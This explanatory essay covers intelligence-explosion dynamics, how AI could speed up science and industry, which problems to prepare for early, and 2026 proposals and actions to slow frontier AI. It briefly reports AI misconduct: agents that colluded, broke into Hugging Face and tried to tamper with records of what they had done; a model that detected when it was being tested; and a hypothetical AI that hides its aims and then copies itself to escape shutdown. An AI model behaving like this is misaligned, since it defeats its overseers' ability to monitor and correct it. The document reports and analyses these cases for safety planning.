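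A slowdown in compute growth could hide an explosion even from people who see every model. Suppose software and compute each account for half of AI progress. If a chip shortage halves compute's contribution while AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast, the overall pace stays the same. A flat trend in the index would look reassuring even though the feedback from AI had become much stronger. The effect would become visible only when software progress sped up further or the supply of chips recovered.

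One year of faster progress at one company can't rule out a temporary burst. The evidence would be stronger if the pace kept rising over several generations of models, including unreleased ones, while growth in staff and in all uses of compute stayed steady or slowed. If the pace falls back under those conditions, the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself.

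## How faster AI research could speed up science and industry

An intelligence explosion would at first improve only AI. Its effect on medicine, energy or manufacturing would depend on how much the new AI sped up research in those fields, and on how quickly people or robots could build what it designed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the likely result is a technology explosion, in which science and technology in general speed up sharply and make a century of progress in less than ten years. They also expect an industrial explosion, in which AI systems and robots build more factories, chips and robots.

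### A century in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers it would take to do the same work, grows about 25-fold a year. This is because each year the same chips can run about ten times as many AI systems of a given ability, and the stock of chips for running them grows 2.5-fold.

This growth adds little to the world's research until around parity, the point at which AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers. Suppose AI systems start by doing the work of 100,000 expert researchers, while there are roughly ten million human researchers. Growing 25-fold a year, they would reach parity in about 17 months. A year later, humans and AI systems together would be doing 13 times as much research as at parity. Writing in 2025, the authors thought parity fairly likely within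 a decade or two.

More research doesn't bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this with the same growth equation that economists apply to AI software, except that A now stands for the level of technology in general. Based on estimates for the whole economy, they set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, which makes the ratio λ/β only about 0.31. At that ratio, technology in general can't sustain its own acceleration the way AI software might, so the supply of AI researchers has to keep growing quickly.

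Making progress ten times as fast first requires research effort to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year, instead of the usual 4%, to hold that pace. Over ten years, this growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort rises gradually instead of jumping at the start, it has to double roughly every year, by the paper's calculation.

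They compare this requirement with two cases for the decade after parity.

| Yearly growth | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | none | 2 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Compute for running AI systems | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| Total increase in ten years | about 10 million times | about 100 trillion times |

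Only the aggressive case includes a software feedback loop. In the conservative case, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and the other trends have slowed, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. The paper calculates that this would bring more than 300 years of progress in a decade. If effort rises smoothly, the paper's equation gives a slightly narrower margin, with about 280 years of progress in the decade and 2.2-fold annual growth in effort needed to deliver a century.

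The weakest assumption in the conservative case is that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year after training runs stop growing. Past improvements may have depended on larger scale, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of only 1.5-fold a year for small-scale training. At that rate, research effort would triple each year if the compute for running AI systems kept doubling annually, which is enough for a century of progress in a decade. If that compute stopped growing too, the decade would bring only about 36 years of progress.

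### What a single burst would achieve

Suppose research effort jumps a hundredfold overnight and then stays at the new level. With the same λ and β, progress becomes about 32 times as fast, and technology doubles in 4.5 years instead of 55. But each doubling makes further progress 5.3 times as hard, so the second doubling takes 24 years and the third 126. Completing the second as quickly as the first would require another ninefold increase in research effort.

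The first decade after the jump would bring as much progress as 78 years at the usual pace, the second as much as 21 years and the third as much as 13. By the third decade, progress would be almost back to normal, even with a hundred times as much research.

### Experiments and other slow steps

So far, the calculation treats research as if it consisted only of thinking. Scientists also need laboratory equipment, test plants and time for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a weight of 0.7, roughly the share of research spending that goes on labour, and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, a 620-fold increase in effective research then takes 620^(1/0.7), or nearly 10,000 times as much thinking. The conservative case provides ten million times as much. (The paper's text gives ten billion at one point, but the growth rates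 in its own table multiply to ten million.)

This formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. It sets the elasticity of substitution, the term used earlier for compute, at 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same weights, unlimited AI labour would raise effective research only 3.3-fold and make progress about 2.5 times as fast. No amount of AI labour would then produce a century of progress in a decade unless laboratories grew as well.

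The economist Charles Jones has long studied how the slowest tasks limit a process when every task is essential, just as tasks that resist automation could limit AI research. The same happens between industries. American farming became so productive that it now accounts for less than 1% of the country's output, so further gains in farming add little to total output. Jones's models still allow explosive growth if machines take over every essential task, so the dispute is about how long it will take to automate the last ones.

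Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. MacAskill and Moorhouse model this with an equation in which researchers gradually run out of tasks they can do in parallel. A ten-million-fold rise in research effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on this assumption.

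They still think a decade of rapid progress is more likely than not. With so much AI labour, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. They could also reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, staffed first by people under AI direction and later by robots. A fixed delay of a few years before discoveries turned into technology would only postpone that decade.

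That last reply works only if the delay occurs once. Drug developers often need the results of one trial before they can design the next. If each round takes five years, they can complete only two in a decade, although AI could help researchers test more and better drugs in each.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that fast fields could make up for slow ones. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology might advance so far that average progress across fields reached a century's worth even if medicine stood still. But they acknowledge that economy-wide productivity doesn't simply follow this average, because a fast-improving industry can shrink as a share of the economy. Estimating the speed-up field by field is safer for planning.

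### Factories that build factories

Robots could relieve the shortage of physical labour in laboratories and industry. Until now, machines have needed people to run and repair them, so adding machines without adding workers eventually stopped raising output. If AI systems and dextrous robots could replace almost all of this labour, factories could make the parts for more factories, power plants and robots.

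The growth rate of this industrial base would depend partly on construction time. Power plants and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, not counting permits, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that could double their number every two years if they only built more factories. If three-quarters of them did this and the rest made other goods, the number would double about every two and a half years.

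Robots might multiply faster. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and can replace a worker who earns $50,000 a year. Because it works almost around the clock, it might do five times as much work, worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it would pay for itself in a little over five months. Mass production could also make robots cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total production. If robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in total production would cut their cost by more than 97%.

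This example shows why investors would want robots, but it doesn't show that anyone could build them so quickly. The value of a robot's work would fall as robots became common, and today's machines may not be able to do the job. In 2025 the authors compared general-purpose robots' dexterity to an extremely drunk person's. They expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable robots. But they think AI could shorten this stage by designing the robots and managing the workers.

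Energy probably wouldn't stop the first several doublings of industry. Humanity's energy production equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A hundredfold increase would require the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. If industry doubled every two and a half years, it would reach that level in about 17 years. Much more growth on Earth would eventually produce too much heat. Fusion plants that produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

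Raw materials are also plentiful. Industry has used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon. But manufacturers can't use ore without mines and refineries, which take time to build. If one essential part of the supply chain took five years to double, the whole system couldn't keep doubling every two and a half years once it had used up any spare capacity.

A population of fruit flies can double its total mass in less than a week, which is some evidence that much faster growth is physically possible. But nobody knows how to build an industrial system that reproduces the way flies do. A doubling time of a few years requires much less new technology than one of weeks, so it is the better assumption for the early stages.

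### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Developers first have to turn better AI methods into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took about forty years.

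Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital study. In a later essay, *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), they warn that AI could help scientists publish far more papers without speeding up progress, because papers aren't in short supply and scientists need time to understand new results and build on them.

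Regulation can cause delays even in an emergency. In 2020 the American drug regulator did not hold its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine until almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. AI could analyse the trial data in minutes, but that would not shorten the notice period.

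The main reply to the objection that adoption would be slow is that slow adopters would be at a large disadvantage. If one country waived construction permits and let its industry double every few years, it could soon have most of the world's industry. Other countries would face strong economic and military pressure to follow.

This reply is more convincing for factories and weapons than for hospitals or schools. A government can order a new weapon without waiting for millions of people to change their habits, but a hospital has to train its staff and win patients' trust. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to expect the benefits to spread slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of dangerous inventions.

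### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could also advance faster than other fields because AI systems are better at it than at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow kind. An AI company could therefore pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration while its models made slow progress in medicine or manufacturing.

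For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, better algorithms must keep improving them. In the earlier example, the feedback paths add up to 1.2, so AI research speeds itself up. Suppose each 1% improvement in algorithms also reduces the effect of further improvements on broad capabilities by 0.4%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.4, or 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15%, while the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 13%.

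A shortage of data could cause this split, because feedback is slower and more expensive in fields such as medicine than in most AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification, since narrow progress would probably include much of mathematics and coding and might later spread to other work. They add that politics and regulation could slow deployment even once AI systems are capable enough.

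### Mathematics and biology

AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics, where computers can easily check results. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but had found a smaller new result while trying. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Human experts had already worked through that proof. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, developed with Claude over about six weeks.

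Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he said he had not yet mastered. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

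The kernel can't check whether the code proves the intended theorem. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's statement matched Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that all 175,187 modules passed the kernel's checks and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The communities certified the proof on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they had also run several other checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

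Four days later, other Anthropic researchers used Claude to produce a version with only about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it on 26 November, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). His 265-page account of the ideas is still incomplete. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof is almost certainly correct, but no person fully understands it yet.

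Other claims from the same month have had less checking:

- **Fluid flow.** Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claim that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a calm fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the result as stronger than the one OpenAI released in September. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) found that the authors had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.
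- **Algebraic complexity.** Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that only AI readers had judged whether Anthropic's formal statements matched the intended claims.
- **Quantum gravity.** A physicist at Stanford and OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to develop a proposed quantum theory of gravity. Other physicists dispute it, and VentureBeat describes it as unverified.

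Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work on anything people can definitely test, including AI research. That is a reason to expect faster progress in narrow capabilities, but a weaker reason to expect it in fields where each test is slow or expensive.

AI can sometimes replace slow laboratory work in biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that determining them by experiment would have taken millions of researcher-years. But AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape, while experiments can also reveal finer details that matter for how a drug works. Even a perfect prediction of a protein's shape wouldn't show that a drug was safe for patients.

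Mathematicians could verify the Riemann proof within a day because they needed only the code and computers to run it, but drug developers have to wait for patients to respond to treatment. A sharp rise in the number of effective new drugs completing trials would therefore be much stronger evidence of a technology explosion than more proofs would.

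## How to decide which problems need work beforehand

Faster science and industry would also bring problems faster, and the institutions that have to handle them would not speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which everything that happened from 1925 to 2025 happens in the ten years after 1925.

### A century of events in ten years

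In this compressed history, people walk on the moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty colonies become independent within a year.

The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in 1962. If it had lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

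The danger is that research would speed up much more than deliberation, law-making and construction. If human thought sped up along with everything else, the same events would just happen sooner. To picture the mismatch, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology develops at its real historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

AI advisers could help people think faster, but people would still have to understand the advice, argue about it and vote. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expects companies to hand work over to AI much sooner than governments, which have stricter rules on privacy and procurement. When his interviewer asked whether Congress could sit around the clock, MacAskill said he doubted that this would be nearly enough.

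### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it could greatly affect how well life goes, now and in the future. The table gives one way each of the main challenges could arise.

| Problem | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | An AI system hides its real aims during training, then spreads copies of itself before anyone can shut it down. |
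| Destructive weapons | A state secretly builds a lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. The whole force would fit in one large aircraft hangar. |
| Concentration of power | A ruler replaces soldiers and police, who might refuse orders, with robots that always obey. |
| Lock-in of values | A regime runs the country through AI officials that never change their values and can be copied exactly. |
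| Status of digital minds | Companies create huge numbers of AI systems that may be conscious, and train them to deny it. |
| Competition for resources in space | The first country with cheap robotic spacecraft claims the best resources and outgrows its rivals without fighting them. |
| Damage to public reasoning | Anyone can produce expert arguments for a false claim, so people start to distrust good arguments too. |
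| Missed benefits | Industries that stand to lose from AI-driven growth persuade governments to restrict it. |

Most of these problems are not about how to build AI, just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines. Solving one problem can make another worse. For example, merging all advanced AI development into a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but would concentrate power.

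### The case for waiting

The simplest argument against early work on problems other than alignment is that only alignment matters. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, it can solve them.

A more modest argument for putting work off is that it will take much less effort later. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today may save patients a few years of waiting, but once AI can search thousands of times faster, the earlier effort will hardly matter. *Which questions can't we punt?* applies this reasoning to research on AI strategy and recommends postponing questions about the later stages of AI development unless there is a specific reason to answer them now.

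A reader's comment on that essay shows how much the value of early work on a question depends on our confidence that AI will help later. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on the question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will add nothing, early work loses about half its expected value. If the chance of AI help is 90%, early work loses about nine-tenths.

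If each extra researcher on a question adds less than the one before, as is usually assumed, this gives a rule for dividing researchers between questions. Suppose 33 researchers can work on two equally important questions, and AI certainly won't help with the first. If there is a 50% chance that AI will take over the second, 22 people should work on the first and 11 on the second. If the chance is 90%, the split should be 30 and 3. The commenter thinks confidence above 90% is rarely justified, so even questions that AI will probably answer deserve some early work.

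### When waiting fails

**The opportunity may disappear if we wait.** Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) compares them to insurance, which a homeowner has to buy before lightning strikes. The United States and China could agree now that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one country had developed it, that country would have much less reason to agree.

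**Preparation may take years.** AI can draft a treaty in minutes, but governments still have to negotiate and ratify it. Officials also need time to learn enough about AI to judge the advice it gives them. Replacing an incompetent leader may have to wait for the next election.

**AI systems may not be trustworthy enough to help yet.** They may become good at persuading people before anyone can rely on them to protect public debate. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. Systems that behave like this can't safely take charge of solving other problems, although people may still be able to use and check their work.

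**The people in power may no longer want help.** A small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize a government or an AI company. More capable AI might later be able to work out how to restore the balance of power, but the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the risk of AI taking over by itself, because AI systems can take power more easily when they work for people who already have some.

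### A triage test

To decide whether a problem can wait, planners can start with the date by which they need a solution and subtract the time for every step that AI can't shorten. This gives the latest safe starting date. The problem can wait if both of these conditions are likely to hold:

1. Before that date, AI will be capable and trustworthy enough to help, and the people who need it will be able to use it.
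2. The people in charge by then will still want to solve the problem.

Suppose a country needs a solution in five years, and building it takes at least three. Construction has to start within two years. The country can wait for AI help that arrives in one year, but waiting for help that arrives in three would make the solution a year late.

Nobody knows these dates precisely, so planners should allow a margin, especially if being late would do permanent damage. They should also ask whether anyone can do useful work yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse see little value in preparing now for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because it will probably arrive late, but they would still like a few people to become experts in it.

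Most problems include some thinking that AI could speed up and some steps that it couldn't, so the test is more useful for the parts of a problem than for the whole.

| Problem | Start now | Leave for later AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine production capacity | Factories, trained staff and plans for delivery | Vaccines for particular viruses |
| Rules for AI in armed forces | Basic limits on its use and on whose orders it follows | Detailed rules for weapons that don't exist yet |
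| A theory of AI moral status | Provisional protections that governments can revise | Most of the theory |

### Vaccine production capacity

Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Faster design therefore helps attackers more than defenders.

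Suppose a new virus has infected 100 people, and the total doubles every week. It reaches about 800,000 after 13 weeks and 100 million after 20. If designing a vaccine takes eight weeks and producing and giving enough doses takes another 26, the response takes 34 weeks. Even if AI could design the vaccine instantly, the response would take 26 weeks. If spare factories and trained staff also halved the time needed to produce and give the doses, it would take 13 weeks.

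The country has to build those factories before the outbreak, but designing the vaccine can wait, because nobody can design one for an unknown virus and later AI will probably do it better. Defences that work against many viruses, such as protective equipment, don't have to wait for a new design.

Cybersecurity is different because software can deliver both the attack and the repair. Chan and colleagues think defence might keep pace there, although organisations can be slow to install repairs.

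### Rules for AI in armed forces

Countries can write military rules without building factories first, but the opportunity to agree on them may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that countries were already setting norms and laws for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they later build. They also suggest that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could use AI to gain that much power, those people will have more reason to oppose limits on it.

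One question to settle early is what a military AI system should do if a president's order may violate the constitution, and how certain it must be before it refuses. Later AI systems could help draft precise rules and check whether armed forces follow them, but they couldn't make governments want rules they had come to see as a disadvantage.

Early rules can also last too long. The last major international agreement on outer space has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Military rules should therefore include dates for review, so that governments can correct mistakes without starting again.

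### A theory of AI moral status

Much of the work on whether AI systems matter morally, and what people would owe them if they do, is reasoning, so it could speed up a lot once AI is good at philosophy. A complete theory also has no obvious deadline, since governments often act before philosophers agree.

The first lasting laws and business practices set a deadline, because they could decide how people treat AI systems for a long time. *Which questions can't we punt?* therefore supports early work on provisional protections and on when the issue will become urgent. It would postpone questions such as exactly how companies should respond to different claims AI systems make about their own experiences. This assumes the world won't soon contain large numbers of AI systems that matter morally. If it might, much more of the theoretical work becomes urgent.

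MacAskill and Moorhouse want more research now on which rights AI systems should have, partly because almost nobody is doing it. They are also wary of leaving the question to AI, because companies can profit both from systems that seem to have feelings and from systems that deny having any. An AI system's conclusions about its own status may therefore reflect how its developer trained it. Early research could at least find better kinds of evidence.

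### What if the forecasts are wrong?

Early work can easily be wasted or aimed at the wrong problem. Good's 1965 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine was wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that even someone who tried hard in 1925 couldn't have foreseen many of the next century's main challenges. The triage test depends on the order in which problems will arise, which is even harder to forecast.

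MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, don't share many of his views. He thinks people who reasoned from underlying causes did better on COVID, solar power and AI, but he tracked their record only informally. He also said he attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and thought the work too speculative to have much effect. It went on to shape the debate about AI risk. This example shows that early work can have influence, but not how often it does or whether the influence is good.

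The best reply is to choose measures that would also help if AI progressed slowly. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm in an intelligence explosion. If it has no other use, it is worth buying only if the chance of an explosion is above 10%. If it would also prevent $500 million of harm without an explosion, the threshold falls to about 5%.

Several measures have this advantage:

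- Protective equipment, far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, and systems for tracking new diseases would also help against ordinary epidemics.
- Civil servants who can use the best AI models securely would be better at their current jobs.
- Emergency plans for sudden job losses or international crises would be useful even if AI were not the cause.
- An independent organisation could test whether AI systems are honest and refuse harmful requests, as Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes. Today's users would benefit too.

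In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that even without an explosion, AI could speed up its own development enough to justify preparing now.

Governments can agree in advance on what would trigger measures that would be too costly or restrictive if AI progress were slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest declaring that an intelligence explosion has begun once AI has automated, for example, half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Governments would also have to agree on who measures this, because companies' figures for how much research AI does can jump when the actual change is small.

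A trigger suits rules that governments can write now and bring into force later, but not vaccine factories, which might take years to build after the trigger. Governments could instead pay for factories that make ordinary vaccines most of the time and can switch quickly in an emergency.

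## Whether and how to slow AI development

Negotiating treaties, building factories and training officials all take time that AI can't shorten, so another way to prepare for an intelligence explosion is to delay it. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said they wanted to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their training. Proposals for slowing down range from a pause of a few weeks to a halt that could last decades.

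Anyone proposing a slowdown has to decide what would trigger it, what it would limit, who would check compliance, and what would end it. The trigger could be a date, an accident, or measured signs of acceleration like those described earlier. The limit could apply to training runs, experiments, the use of AI systems as researchers, or monthly gains in capability. These choices determine how much time a slowdown provides and who can use that time.

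### What a six-month hold would provide

Suppose governments stop companies from training more capable models for six months. That gives legislators six months to pass a law and builders six months to work on a factory. But if AI systems make safety research ten times as fast, and researchers can keep using them during the pause, they could do what would have taken sixty months at the old pace.

Sixty months is the maximum. People will still have to do some of the work, such as checking results from AI systems they can't fully trust. The table shows how this reduces the gain if AI does everything else ten times as fast.

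| Share of safety research that people must do | Months of work done in a six-month hold |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 10% | 32 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 11 |
| All, because the hold also bans AI researchers | 6 |

Other things could reduce the gain further. Safety experiments need chips, so a hold that shut down data centres would slow those experiments too. Findings about today's models may not apply to their successors. AI currently seems to make a typical researcher only about 1.5 to 2 times as productive, so a hold that began now might provide 9 to 12 months of safety work.

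Pausing AI development later would give safety researchers more help from AI, but the later models would also be more dangerous to use and more tempting to steal.

### From reporting rules to an international halt

Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies must report. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast capabilities are rising and how companies supervise the AI systems they use internally. Outside auditors could test a system before a company uses it for research, or work inside the company, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

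Chan and colleagues also suggest ways to limit the pace. Governments could cap how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or allow further development only if a company meets safety requirements. They could work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs. They could also require companies to run some automated research in facilities with no connection to outside networks. Isolation wouldn't necessarily slow research, but it would make it harder for thieves to take a model or for an AI system to escape.

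In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

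In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined principles for legislation. According to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block either step. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

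The waiting period would set a minimum generation time. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, however short training became, and a 60-day wait would allow about six. As explained earlier, such a minimum rules out infinite growth in a finite time but still allows very fast progress. The previous model could also keep doing research during the wait.

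Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI, who objects that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. That is a fair criticism of the waiting period, though the safety thresholds could slow progress more if they were strict enough. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. They fear that companies would keep taking dangerous risks with official approval.

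Paul Christiano wants companies to slow down now. In the Hinton Lectures, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, though he stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. He would pause improvements to frontier algorithms until security and alignment are good enough to continue.

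According to thezvi, the AI Futures Project says that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, the ideal response is an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Its longer plan is *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), which Chan and colleagues cite on verifying agreements and deterring other countries from scaling up automated research. The date in the title suggests a delay of many years.

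The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes the strictest limits. It has drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence. The agreement would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, but people could keep using existing AI. Countries would locate and monitor AI chips in stages.

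| Proposal | Trigger | Main limit | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Evidence of risk, with measures ready in advance | Growth in capabilities and automated research | Auditors and governments | Companies meet safety requirements |
| Amodei | Each new frontier model | Using the model to build its successors | Embedded evaluators and licensed testers | The wait expires and the model meets safety thresholds |
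| Christiano | The current level of risk | Frontier algorithmic progress | Shared standards, with international coordination | Security, governance and alignment are good enough |
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher expected soon | Frontier development | Companies first, then countries | An international agreement sets new terms |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | An agreement between countries | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Countries that monitor one another's chips | Development can continue without extreme risk |

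The milder proposals could be first steps toward the stricter ones. A government can't enforce a limit on automated research without knowing how much of it companies do, and a country is unlikely to accept a halt if it can't check whether its rivals are complying.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July, after the Hugging Face incident, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They called on the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or commit anyone to one. According to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive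 and senior executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan support preparing tools now and deciding later whether to use them, with slowing down as one option held in reserve. Writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, they argue that good preparation might let society manage the risks of automated research while AI advances faster than it does today.

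OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks in August, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that outside testers then found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI still released it.

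In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company itself would decide when to restart. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

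Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and promised to wait 14 days before using a new one to improve future models.

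These are promises that Anthropic can change. A 14-day wait would lengthen a three-month round by only about 15%, and the wait alone would still allow up to 26 rounds a year. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic exempts alignment and security work, so it decides for itself which research the wait covers. One benefit of the exemption is that safety researchers can use the newest model before anyone uses it to build a more capable one.

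Governments made no stronger commitments on the pace of AI development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to his own for outside evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

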